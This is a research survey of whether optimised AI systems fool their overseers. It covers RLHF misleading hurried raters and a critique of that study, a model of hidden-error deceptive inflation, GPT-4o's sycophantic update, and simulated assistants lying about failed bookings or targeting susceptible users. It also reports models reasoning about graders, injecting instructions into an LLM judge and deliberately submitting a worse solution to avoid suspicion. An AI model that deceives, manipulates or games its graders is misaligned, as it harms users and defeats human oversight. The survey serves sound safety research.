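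These results answer much of the objection that the judges lacked practice. Practice took little computation and protected KataGo against the attacks it had seen. It also made new ones harder to find. But it didn't teach the program the general lesson about rings, which Tseng and colleagues note is easy to explain to beginners. Each policy trained against a judge is a new attacker, with hundreds of training steps in which to search for an attack the judge has never seen. Much more varied practice might still work. The researchers could include only a limited variety of attacks in the nine-round defence, because finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

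### Whether defence catches up as models grow

*Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied attack and defense in language models that sort texts into categories, such as spam or not spam. Doubling the computation for both the attack and the defensive training favored the attacker at every model size studied. However, larger models benefited more from defensive training, and if that trend continued, the defender would eventually gain the advantage. This forecast concerns models much larger than those tested, and sorting texts is a narrower task than judging long answers.

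In March 2023, FAR AI's researchers guessed at whether and when AI systems would become robust enough that nobody could practically exploit them to cause a catastrophe, even if smaller errors remained. In *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, they gave a 20% chance that this happens before AI transforms the world, a 45% chance that it happens afterwards, and a 35% chance that it never happens. The reasons behind these guesses still apply.

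The researchers pointed out that more capable models are often harder to fool. Image classifiers first trained on a broad range of data resist attacks better, for instance, and many failures may show that current systems understand less than they seem to. But defences tend to reduce accuracy. One of the best protected image classifiers of 2022 got 84% of ordinary pictures right, a level unprotected ones had reached four years earlier. Developers who want the most capable judge may therefore have a reason to leave it unprotected.

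The researchers also suggested that people may have similar weaknesses. These would be harder to find, because experiments on people are expensive and nobody can yet examine a brain's workings the way attackers can examine a network's.

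## Whether RLHF teaches models to mislead human raters

Most of the evidence so far about fooled overseers comes from models that judge other models. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) instead used 150 hours of human judging to test whether ordinary RLHF makes a model better at persuading people that it is right when it is wrong. They concluded that it does, and their study became the best-known evidence for that claim. Three researchers who set out to build on the study then found that, in one of its two tasks, the models had never received most of the text the questions were about.

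Earlier studies had mostly produced misleading models on purpose, for example by telling a model to deceive or by using a reward designed to go wrong. Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether models also become misleading when nobody intends it.

### Two tasks for hurried raters

In the reading task, each question concerned a passage of about 5,000 tokens and came with two possible answers, the right one and the most tempting wrong one. The policy, Llama 2 7B, had to pick an answer and argue for it. The researchers trained it separately against two reward models. One was trained on people's verdicts on answers and arguments in this task. The other was a general reward model trained on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two models.

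In the programming task, DeepSeek-Coder 7B wrote programs for algorithmic problems. A program counted as correct if it passed all of the dataset's tests for its problem, an average of 34. The researchers had too few human verdicts to train a reward model, so they based the reward on how they saw raters check programs. The raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests for each program, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This rule agreed with raters' verdicts almost as well as a second rater did (a correlation of 0.59, against 0.63).

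The raters were 35 freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering. The researchers had hired more, but dropped those who did badly or cheated in a trial round. Raters earned more for correct verdicts and didn't know whether an output came from before or after RLHF. The students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The freelancers could see the passage but had only three minutes. Most people need about 15 minutes to read 5,000 tokens, so the freelancers could do little more than search the passage for support.

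### More approval without more right answers

RLHF raised approval in all three settings, while correctness barely changed. Correctness fell slightly with the general reward model, by 1.8 percentage points according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that builds on the result.

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Raters' verdicts that were wrong | Wrong answers that raters accepted |
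|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model for this task | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The study's main result, shown in the last column, is that false positives rose by 24.1 points for reading and 18.3 for programming. In programming, approvals and raters' errors rose by almost the same amount, which suggests that nearly all the extra approvals went to incorrect programs. After RLHF, raters in one of the reading settings did worse than random guessing.

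The researchers measured false positives only on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so that they were comparing the same questions. There were about 100 of these in each setting, so each rise is uncertain by roughly 13 points in either direction. Even with that wide margin, chance alone is unlikely to explain the rises.

Between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after RLHF, so a few gullible raters don't explain the result. Nor did the raters put in less effort, since the readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and the programmers spent slightly longer on the post-RLHF programs and wrote slightly more tests.

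The researchers also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models gave more right answers, and their wrong answers fooled raters much less often than those of the models trained on the flawed rewards. So most of the damage came from the flaws in the reward rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

### How the wrong answers persuaded people

One question was about what redirecting funds would do in connection with open-access journals, which are free to read. The model chose the wrong answer both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, it gave a vague, general argument. Afterwards, it made up statistics about savings of billions of dollars, and a rater replied, "Agree! statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct."

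Other answers quoted real lines selectively. The model argued that the robot rulers in a science fiction story were aliens. Raters had noticed that the earlier model's quotations didn't support this claim, but the lines the later model chose convinced them. The earlier model also contradicted itself more, sometimes defending one answer at the start and the other at the end. RLHF made the model's arguments more consistent without making its answers more accurate.

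Wrong programs became harder to catch in a similar way after RLHF. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 26.8% of the tests in the dataset. The earlier model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the dataset's tests but failed the first test the rater tried. The wrong programs also had fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so raters relied on tests instead of reading the code.

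The programs written after RLHF also contained fewer obvious errors. One task was to determine whether a cinema clerk with no money in the till could give every customer the right change. Raters quickly rejected the program written before RLHF because one line looked likely to fail at the edge of a list. The program written after RLHF had no such line and passed all five of the rater's tests, even though it was wrong.

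These arguments are much less persuasive than the unreasonably compelling argument Christiano imagined. A rater with enough time to read the whole passage would probably have rejected most of them.

Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that reads a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code when a certain trigger appeared. It did little better than guessing on programs written by the RLHF-trained model. A detector that catches planted misbehaviour may therefore miss errors that training produced by accident.

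### The story that the reward model never saw

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll presented their re-examination, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, at a machine learning conference in 2026. They reproduced the original training curves for the reading task with the general reward model, but found that the trained policy gave the same letter, either always A or always B, about 98% of the time. The starting model that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

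The likely reason, found in the code, is that the policy received only about the first 480 tokens of each story, roughly a tenth of the average length. Chandna and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether the shortened stories contained enough information to answer the questions. It judged that about 86% to 88% of the questions couldn't be answered from the shortened text, so the policy could only guess on those.

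The reward model had even less information, since it saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but none of the story. It therefore could not determine which answer was right or whether a quotation was real, and could reward only what sounded right. An appendix table in the original paper shows that the story was not among the inputs, but the critics point out that the paper never discusses the omission.

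They then repeated the training with several changes. Both models received the full story, and Llama 3.1 8B replaced Llama 2, which can't handle texts that long. The policy reasoned before answering, and the new prompts described a check that marks whether each quotation appears in the story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original training it had fallen from about 52% to 50%. The reward rose along with accuracy, so the hacking had disappeared.

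To test which of these changes mattered, the critics kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories again. Accuracy then stayed close to chance, so access to the story accounts for most of the improvement. But the original pattern, in which the reward rises while accuracy falls, did not return. This result contradicts the critics' claim that the missing text was entirely responsible for the hacking. The older model or prompts must have played some part.

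Their test for hacking also doesn't measure what worried Wen and colleagues most, which was that people accepted more wrong answers. That increase was the striking change in the original experiment, where accuracy fell by less than two points, and it can happen even when accuracy doesn't change. Chandna and colleagues didn't show the new policy's arguments to any raters, so nobody knows whether its remaining wrong answers, more than a quarter of the total, had become more persuasive. They argue that a policy must fool its reward model before it can learn to fool people, which is plausible for this kind of training.

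The rerun covered one of the three settings. The critics expect the other reading setting to have the same fault, because its reward model was also trained without the stories. They are more cautious about the programming setting, where the experiment's code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which could have encouraged dense, unreadable code. Still, they write in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a fuller version of the critique, that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect.

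### The original authors' reply

The fuller version also includes a reply from Wen's team. They describe the work as a model organism, meaning a system that researchers build with a known fault to study its effects. They write that they designed the flaws in the reward but not the deception, since they never prompted the models to deceive, trained them on examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it. They also argue that the effect on people still counts as unintended, because people with access to the story are quite different from a reward model without it.

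They also defend the setup as realistic. Human raters with limited time can't check a long text, and the team withheld the story from the reward model to simulate this. Popular training software also commonly cuts off long inputs. The leading laboratories can probably afford to train on full texts, but many other companies can't. The team accepts that people may disagree about which deception counts as intended.

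The point about raters has some force, since a reward model learns raters' habit of approving answers they haven't checked. But raters had three minutes with the story, and withholding all of it from the reward model is an extreme way to represent that limit. The reply is a weaker defense of withholding the story from the policy, since a developer who wants correct answers has every reason to give the policy the text that contains them.

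Describing the work as a model organism also fits badly with the original paper, which contrasted its "standard, innocuous practices" with studies that used rewards designed to be hacked. A commenter on the critique checked several papers that cite the study and found that they had assumed the setup was natural. Some citations are cautious enough to remain accurate despite the dispute. For example, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) cites the study only as showing that RLHF can encourage convincing but flawed outputs.

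The programming result now seems the better evidence. It involved real people, they could run the programs, and most of the problem descriptions were complete. But the reward came from a script that imitated hurried raters, so strictly speaking the experiment shows what happens when a policy trains against two easy tests. The policy learned to write programs that also passed other people's easy tests, which is worrying for anyone who relies on quick checks, though it is weaker evidence about reward models trained on human preferences. Both policies were also small models from 2023.

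### When hiding a failure earns a better rating

Both sides agree that an overseer who lacks information may reward the wrong thing. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modeled the consequences mathematically in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In their model, an assistant sees everything that happens, while the rater sees only part of it, such as a log file. The rater infers what probably happened and rates the assistant accordingly.

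Let J be the true average value of what a policy does, and J_obs the average value that the rater believes it has. RLHF then favours the policy with the highest J_obs. The two quantities are related by

J_obs − J = E⁺ − E⁻

where E⁺ is the average amount by which the rater overrates the results, and E⁻ the average amount by which they underrate them. Now compare the truly best policy with the one that looks best, assuming that neither is best in both respects. The policy that looks best has a higher J_obs and a lower J, so the left side of the equation is larger for it. The right side must be larger too, which means that E⁺ has gone up, E⁻ has gone down, or both.

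Lang and colleagues define two faults. A policy shows deceptive inflation when it gets better ratings and the rater overrates it more. It shows overjustification when it makes the rater underrate it less but loses real value in doing so. They prove that the policy that looks best to the rater must show at least one of these faults, assuming that what happened fully determines what the rater sees.

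In one of their scenarios, given here with invented numbers, an assistant tries to install a program and succeeds half the time. Success is worth 10. A failure with a visible error message is worth −4, because the user has to fix it. The assistant can also suppress error messages, and a hidden failure is worth −6, because the user doesn't know that anything needs fixing. Successful installations look the same whether or not the assistant suppresses errors.

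When the assistant hides a failed installation, the log contains nothing about the program. The rater thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant hid an error, which would be worth −6, and a 90% chance that it never tried to install the program, which would be worth 0. The rater therefore gives this log a rating of 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

| What the assistant does | True average value | Average rating |
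|---|---|---|
| Installs and shows errors | 3 | 3 |
| Installs and hides errors | 2 | 4.7 |
| Doesn't try | 0 | −0.6 |

The assistant serves the user best by showing its errors, but it gets the highest rating by hiding them, so RLHF teaches it to hide them. Hidden failures make up half of all attempts, and the rater overrates each one by 5.4 points, so the average rating is 2.7 points above the true value.

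A more suspicious rater would prevent this. If p is the probability that an empty log means a hidden error, hiding errors earns an average rating of 5 − 3p, which is below 3 when p is above two thirds. The rater could also learn that this assistant always tries and always hides its errors, and would then take every empty log as a failure and correctly rate the policy at 2.

But a rater's suspicion can also do harm. Suppose another program always installs successfully without writing anything in the log, and this outcome is worth 10. The assistant can add a long report, but users dislike reading it, so the value drops to 8. A rater who thinks there is only a 60% chance that an empty log means success gives the silent installation a 6 and the long report an 8. RLHF then trains the assistant to write reports that users don't want, a failure called overjustification.

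Lang and colleagues trained simple simulated assistants with simulated raters. In the scenario with hidden errors, the assistant changed its behaviour exactly where the theory predicted. Training that accounted for what the rater could see found the truly best action in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. This method required knowing the rater's beliefs exactly, which nobody does for a real person.

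The rater in this model weighs the available evidence sensibly and still rewards concealment, which differs from the breakdown of judgment that Christiano predicted. This rater mainly needs to see the error messages, and extra reasoning would help little. Wen's readers fell between these two cases, because they could look at any part of the story but didn't have time to look at all of it.

The theorem compares perfectly optimised policies, so it doesn't predict how far real training will go or how much value it will lose. It helps explain the dispute over the reading task, though. Without the story, the reward model rewarded arguments that sounded good, and the policy had no honest way to earn the reward. Chandna and colleagues restored the story to both at once, so their experiment can't show which omission did more harm.

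### Assistants that knew the facts

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied a case in which the policy did have the facts. A shopping assistant could see a table of product features, while the customer could see at most the prices and had to ask about everything else. As the assistant was trained on immediate ratings, customer satisfaction rose steadily but the real value of purchases fell, until customers would on average have done better to buy nothing. In one example, the trained assistant falsely told a customer who wanted 8K resolution that two televisions had it.

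*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) looked more closely at these models, measuring how often the assistant claimed that the cheapest product had the feature the customer had asked for. When the product lacked the feature, the share of answers making this claim rose from 11.8% before RLHF to 67.9% afterwards. When the table didn't show whether the product had it, the share rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. The probabilities the model gave when asked directly about the facts hadn't become correspondingly less accurate, so it seems to have stopped reporting information it had.

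The objection about missing text doesn't apply here, since the assistant could have told the truth. But another language model, Llama 3.1 70B, played the customer and supplied the ratings. Real people took part only after training, in an online study. They made better purchases and were more satisfied with assistants whose simulated customers had learned how the purchase turned out before rating it. This supports the idea that the missing information caused the false claims, but it doesn't show that ratings from real people would have done the same.

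Other recent experiments can measure how easily people are misled, but they leave out the training, so they can't show whether RLHF makes a model more likely to mislead people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), several groups of 25 people judged whether a model's answers were correct. People accepted more answers when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), researchers instructed GPT-4.5 to argue for assigned positions, some of them false, and allowed it to make things up.

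### What a decisive experiment needs

*AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (2026) proposes separately measuring how often a model tries to persuade people of something wrong, including unprompted, and how often people give in. For the second measurement, some people would get advice from an AI that argues well for the right answer, and others from one that argues for a wrong answer. More aggressive persuasion may work better when it goes unnoticed, but people are also more likely to notice it.

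To test RLHF itself, researchers would need to give the policy everything required to answer correctly, so that it could answer honestly. They would have to train the reward model on real people's preferences, and should give it the same information those people had. New raters would then judge outputs from several stages of training without knowing which stage each came from. They should judge both right and wrong answers, so that researchers can distinguish a model that makes people accept everything from one that makes its errors look better than its correct work.

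The most informative experiment would vary separately how much the raters can see and how long they have. If the rise in false positives disappears when raters have the full text and no time limit, the cause was missing information or haste. If careful raters still accept more wrong answers under those conditions as training continues, that would be much closer to the failure Christiano predicted. Researchers could then explain to the raters how each argument had misled them and ask whether they still approved of the answer.

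The time required is a large part of why nobody has done this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in false positives from 30% to 40%, researchers need verdicts on about 350 wrong answers from each version of the model. At ten minutes per verdict, comparing two versions takes nearly 120 hours. Judging right answers as well, or giving raters more time, would add to that total.

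## Other human weaknesses that optimisers have found

Paid raters are expensive, but chatbot users rate answers for free. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI collected their thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Training a model on these clicks makes users its overseers. That April, such training helped produce a model that OpenAI had to withdraw within days.

### The update that flattered its users

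OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including fresher data and new ways of using memory and user feedback. One change added a reward signal based on users' clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

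Adding a second training signal can make training favour flattery even if the original signal is unchanged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal gives a balanced answer 8 points and a flattering one 6, while a signal based on users' clicks gives them 6 and 9. If the click signal carries a share w of the total weight, the balanced answer scores 8 − 2w and the flattering one 6 + 3w, so training favours flattery once w exceeds 0.4. OpenAI's accounts don't give the real weights.

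OpenAI's standard evaluations of the new model generally looked good, but none of those it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and released the update, and later admitted that this was the wrong call.

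The trial with users was very unlikely to reveal the fault because it relied on clicks, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The new signal also rewarded clicks, and a fault that raises approval improves the results of such a trial.

By Sunday OpenAI could tell from the model's use that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to treat bad behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch, even when users like the model.

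This is a rare documented case of real people's approval pushing a widely used model in the wrong direction. It has gaps as evidence for Christiano's prediction. OpenAI changed several things at once and described its own diagnosis as early, so outsiders can't tell how much of the flattery came from the clicks. Flattery is also an old way to win approval that an optimiser can find without a powerful search, and people noticed it within days.

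### A susceptible two per cent

About half a year earlier, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had tried this kind of training in simulation. Their main policy was Llama 3 8B, and other language models played the users and supplied the clicks. Although the policy had already been through safety training, it learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds.

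| Conversation | What the simulated users rewarded | What the policy learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Hearing nothing about the error | To claim success, or to cast doubt on the trip |
| Advice on a risky first step, such as smoking | The conversation after a pleasant first try | To leave out the drawbacks |
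| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In the therapy setting, the researchers then made only some of the users susceptible. The policy could read a short description of each user, which hinted at whether they were dependent and easily convinced. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the policy learned to encourage their harmful wishes while giving everyone else sound advice. The effect persisted when the descriptions no longer mentioned gullibility.

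Each user is the only judge of their own conversation, so a susceptible 2% can't be outvoted as they would be on a panel of raters. The policy therefore earns the most reward by treating susceptible users differently from the rest. Paid raters are harder to target, since a model usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

Targeting also makes the problem hard to find. Someone who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user. On standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, the targeted policy scored the same as the model before training.

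The remedies worked poorly. Safety examples barely reduced the harmful advice, even when they made up three quarters of the training data, but they improved the test scores, which could give developers false confidence. Adding another overseer, a separate model that removed harmful conversations before the policy could learn from them, helped in some settings. In the booking setting it stopped the lies about successful bookings, but the policy learned to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather, which the separate model did not catch.

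All the users were simulated, and the researchers wrote the susceptibility into them. The experiment therefore shows what training does when susceptible people exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues argue that it is plausible that a small fraction of real users are susceptible, and concede that their advice setting is unrealistic. They cited the experiment by Wen and colleagues as evidence from real people, but later criticism has weakened that evidence.

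Later work only partly fills the gap. In 2025, Liang and colleagues trained shopping assistants that also learned to make false claims, but again from simulated ratings. The GPT-4o episode involved real users, but OpenAI's accounts of it don't cover whether the model treated some users differently from others.

### Opponents trained to steer people's choices

Psychologists have come closer to the predicted attack by training programs solely to steer people. Because such training takes far more attempts than volunteers would sit through, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained a neural network to imitate how people play a simple game. They then used reinforcement learning to train an adversary against the imitation, and tested the adversary on new people. Christiano had argued that a good imitator inherits a person's weaknesses. This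 method relies on the reverse, that people share the weaknesses the adversary finds in the imitator.

In the first game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and earned a cent whenever a smiley face appeared. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay, aiming to steer players toward one target square. It had to place exactly 25 rewards behind each square, yet 157 people chose the target 70% of the time. The adversary paid out on the target early on, then placed the other square's rewards on turns when the player was unlikely to pick it, so players missed most of them.

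The trick depended on human habits. An adversary trained against a standard learning algorithm reached only 58% against the researchers' model of human behaviour.

In the second game, people had to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The adversary controlled only when the rare shapes appeared, and it had no information about how a player was doing. Its timing caused a small increase in the average number of errors, from 9.5 to 11.7 in 350 trials.

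The third was a ten-round trust game. In each round the player could invest up to 20 units, the experimenter tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to pay back. An adversary trained to maximise its own earnings repaid generously at first, then cut its repayments sharply and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than one trained to equalise the two players' earnings.

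The players' judgment didn't obviously fail, since someone who sees one square pay more often than the other has a good reason to prefer it. Like the rater who sees only a log file, they drew sensible conclusions from evidence that somebody else had arranged. They were also playing for a few cents, and nobody had warned them that the program was trying to steer them.

People can design an equally effective opponent without machine learning. Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem (2025), in *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*, describe their winning entry in an international competition with the same rule of 25 rewards per option. Their algorithm placed the target option's rewards in a regular pattern with slowly growing gaps, and broke off the pattern whenever a player tried the other option. The 262 players chose the target 69.8% of the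 time on average. The attraction left players with fewer rewards, since those who divided their choices fairly evenly found 28 on average and the rest found 24.6.

The trained adversary achieved almost the same result. The figures come from separate experiments, but they suggest that the optimiser had found little that a psychologist couldn't work out. Even against opponents built to steer their choices, people chose the other option about 30% of the time.

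### Pictures that mislead a classifier and a person

Alterations designed to fool image classifiers can also mislead people who see the pictures briefly. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs so that ten classifiers would mistake, for example, a cat for a dog. They showed the pictures to 38 people for about a fifteenth of a second each. As a control, they added the same alteration upside down, which degrades the picture about as much but no longer misleads classifiers. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, an overlapping team, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), report that people's error rate in an experiment of this design was 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the control.

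The 2023 team also removed the time limit. In three experiments with nearly 400 people each, participants saw two altered copies of the same picture and chose, for example, the more cat-like one. Their choices matched the classifier's 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance. In one experiment, the smallest alteration, which changed no colour value by more than 2 on a scale of 255, produced 52% agreement, where chance is 50%. A classifier that the researchers had not used to design the alteration gave the intended response 85.3% of the time. People asked to name what a single altered picture showed were seldom wrong. Veerabadran and colleagues worry that even a weak bias could matter across a whole population.

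Larger alterations had far stronger effects when they were designed using classifiers trained on altered images to resist small changes. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) tested such alterations on people, who saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among nine kinds of animal. The designed changes made about 90% of answers differ from the original category, at a size where random changes don't affect people's answers. When the researchers aimed for a particular animal, people named it 60% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. Changes designed using an ordinary classifier had almost no effect. Viewing times of up to 0.8 seconds made little difference.

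It isn't clear that these people were mistaken. An alteration that gives a picture of a dog some recognisable features of a cat has partly changed what the picture shows. Elsayed and colleagues discuss this problem and assume that a small enough change doesn't alter the right answer. That is easy to accept for a change of two steps in brightness, but much harder for one that makes most viewers name a chosen animal.

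Other researchers doubt how much people and classifiers have in common. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, Dujmović and colleagues (2020) re-examined earlier experiments and found that people's agreement with classifiers was weak and varied greatly between people and between images. Much of it seemed to come from educated guesses based on colour and other superficial features, helped by the short list of possible answers. When the researchers controlled for these factors, agreement fell to near chance. Their criticism predates the two 2023 studies, which used different images and tests.

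The newest evidence also points to large differences between people and classifiers. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two attack-resistant classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two was right. Each of the four classifiers tested matched people's choices about half the time, while the majority choice of the other participants matched them about 86% of the time.

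The first of these figures is less striking than it looks, because the average had to be 50%. Whichever category a person picked, one classifier in the pair chose it and the other didn't. A better test used 17 other resistant classifiers that weren't used to make the images. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, whereas people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. An optimiser that uses such a classifier as a stand-in for people will therefore find many errors that people don't share, and would need a better imitation of a person to avoid wasting effort on them.

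### Optimised persuasion

In the 2023 talk *Adversarial Examples Transfer from Machines to Humans*, Sohl-Dickstein worried less about altered photographs than about AI that composes video, sound and text to manipulate a particular person. Experiments haven't gone that far, but researchers have begun to optimise whole images and arguments for their effect on choices and opinions.

In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep and colleagues (2026) started with pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates. An AI judge compared versions of a picture and suggested improvements, an image generator applied them, and the process repeated for up to 30 rounds. The researchers optimised the pictures only for AI judges, but then showed them to 154 people in online studies. In pairwise comparisons, people chose the original pictures about 30% of the time and the optimised ones 62% to 68% of the time.

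Most of that gain came before the search started. A single request to make a picture more appealing raised the figure to between 56% and 62%, and only one of the three search methods then added a statistically clear improvement. The edits were also changes that people might sensibly prefer, such as formal clothes on a job candidate, better furniture in a hotel room or less clutter around a house. If the real room lacks that furniture, the picture gives the customer false information, but the customer's judgment may still be sound.

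*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger test, in which 19 language models discussed 707 political issues with nearly 77,000 people. One form of training used best-of-n selection, in which a reward model fitted to earlier conversations picked the candidate reply it predicted would be most persuasive. Training for persuasiveness increased the models' effect on opinions by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive combination moved people's opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale.

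The models persuaded mainly by supplying many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also made more of those claims false. This looks like overoptimisation against real people. But a change of political opinion is seldom plainly right or wrong, and the participants had no particular reason to check each claim in a conversation. A person who moves 16 points after hearing a long list of apparent facts may be responding reasonably to bad information.

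None of these experiments produced a short input that reliably makes a careful, forewarned person approve something plainly wrong. Few researchers have looked for anything similar. In their paper *Position* (2025), Fan, Zhang and Yuan searched a list of 9,275 papers on adversarial examples from 2021 to 2025 and found only nine that dealt meaningfully with human factors. They tested their own attack, which makes an AI adviser err when people trust it most, only in simulation. Because so few researchers have looked, the failure to find such an input is weak evidence that people are immune to one.

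## Models that aim at their grader

Almost all the attacks described so far came from outside researchers or from the training process, and the policy did not need to know it was being judged. Some recent models, however, reason about their grader, the usual name in these studies for an overseer that scores outputs. In one example, a user asked for a random odd number, but a stray block of data beside the request mentioned a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should output an even number and answered 4.

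*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and bases its behaviour on what it believes the grader rewards. A model that does this could look for an overseer's errors by reasoning about them, without first having to come across one by chance during training.

### Reward-seeking without reward hacking

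Reward-seeking and reward hacking can each occur without the other. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, describes a boat in a racing game that learned to spin in circles because this scored points. The program hacked its reward but had no concept of a grader. A coding model, by contrast, may notice that it could fake a test result, reason that a grader would probably catch it, and write proper code instead. It behaves as intended, but perhaps only while it expects a grader to be watching.

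Outputs alone therefore can't show whether a model is aiming at its grader. Its written reasoning may show this, but a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and the reasoning it writes may have little to do with what it does. Signals inside the network can reveal unspoken awareness of a grader, though that awareness may not affect the model's behaviour. The best evidence comes from changing what a model believes about its grader and seeing whether its behaviour changes.

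### What developers have found in their own models

In April 2026 Anthropic published a system card, a developer's report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Mythos Preview. *Section 4a*, an outside summary of part of that card, reports fewer than ten cases in early use in which the model tried to inject instructions into an LLM judge. The summary doesn't record whether any attempt worked, but these cases are the closest thing in the developers' reports to a policy deliberately attacking an overseer.

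The summary also mentions occasional signs of unspoken reasoning about how a grader would score the model's work, including attempts at concealment. Højmark and colleagues describe another case from the card, in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 measures unspoken awareness more systematically. The researchers picked 50 random points in each coding transcript they examined and used a tool to translate the network's internal activity at those points into short descriptions. A Claude model then judged whether the descriptions showed only a belief that a grader existed or an intention to exploit it.

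Signs that a model was merely aware of the grader were much more common than signs that it intended to exploit it. Signs of intent appeared almost only in training environments that Anthropic had classed as especially exploitable. Both kinds of signs became more frequent in those environments as training went on. A monitor that read only the written reasoning flagged far fewer episodes.

The translation tool sometimes produces made-up details, but simpler detectors gave broadly similar results. When the researchers suppressed the internal signal for grader awareness, the model showed less of some behaviour that graders had rewarded, mostly habits of style and presentation. The awareness therefore had some effect, but suppressing it didn't make the model strikingly more misaligned. Anthropic cautions that it ran these tests on a version that differed from the released model in important ways.

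Højmark and colleagues collect similar findings about other models:

- A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading.
- On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, two versions of OpenAI's o3 wrote about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Written reasoning therefore misses some cases.
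- METR, an independent evaluator, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same set-up. Some of these actions targeted the evaluation itself rather than the task.

A shorter account by the same team, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), classifies Anthropic's results as evidence of awareness rather than direct measurements of reward-seeking.

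### Two copies of a model with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs about its grader change its behaviour. They used four checkpoints (versions saved during training) from a run that taught o3 new abilities and included no safety training.

Telling a model in the prompt what its grader wants is unreliable, because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested. One model decided to side with the user because it thought graders would reward that. The researchers therefore changed the model's beliefs by training it further. They had a language model write thousands of news articles, memos, academic papers and other documents about a fictional world in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They trained one copy of o3 on these documents and another on a set with the two preferences swapped.

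The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If A and B are the two styles, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants A, users want B) − R(grader wants B, users want A)

where R is the share of programs written in style A. A model that follows the grader has a positive gap, and one that follows users has a negative gap.

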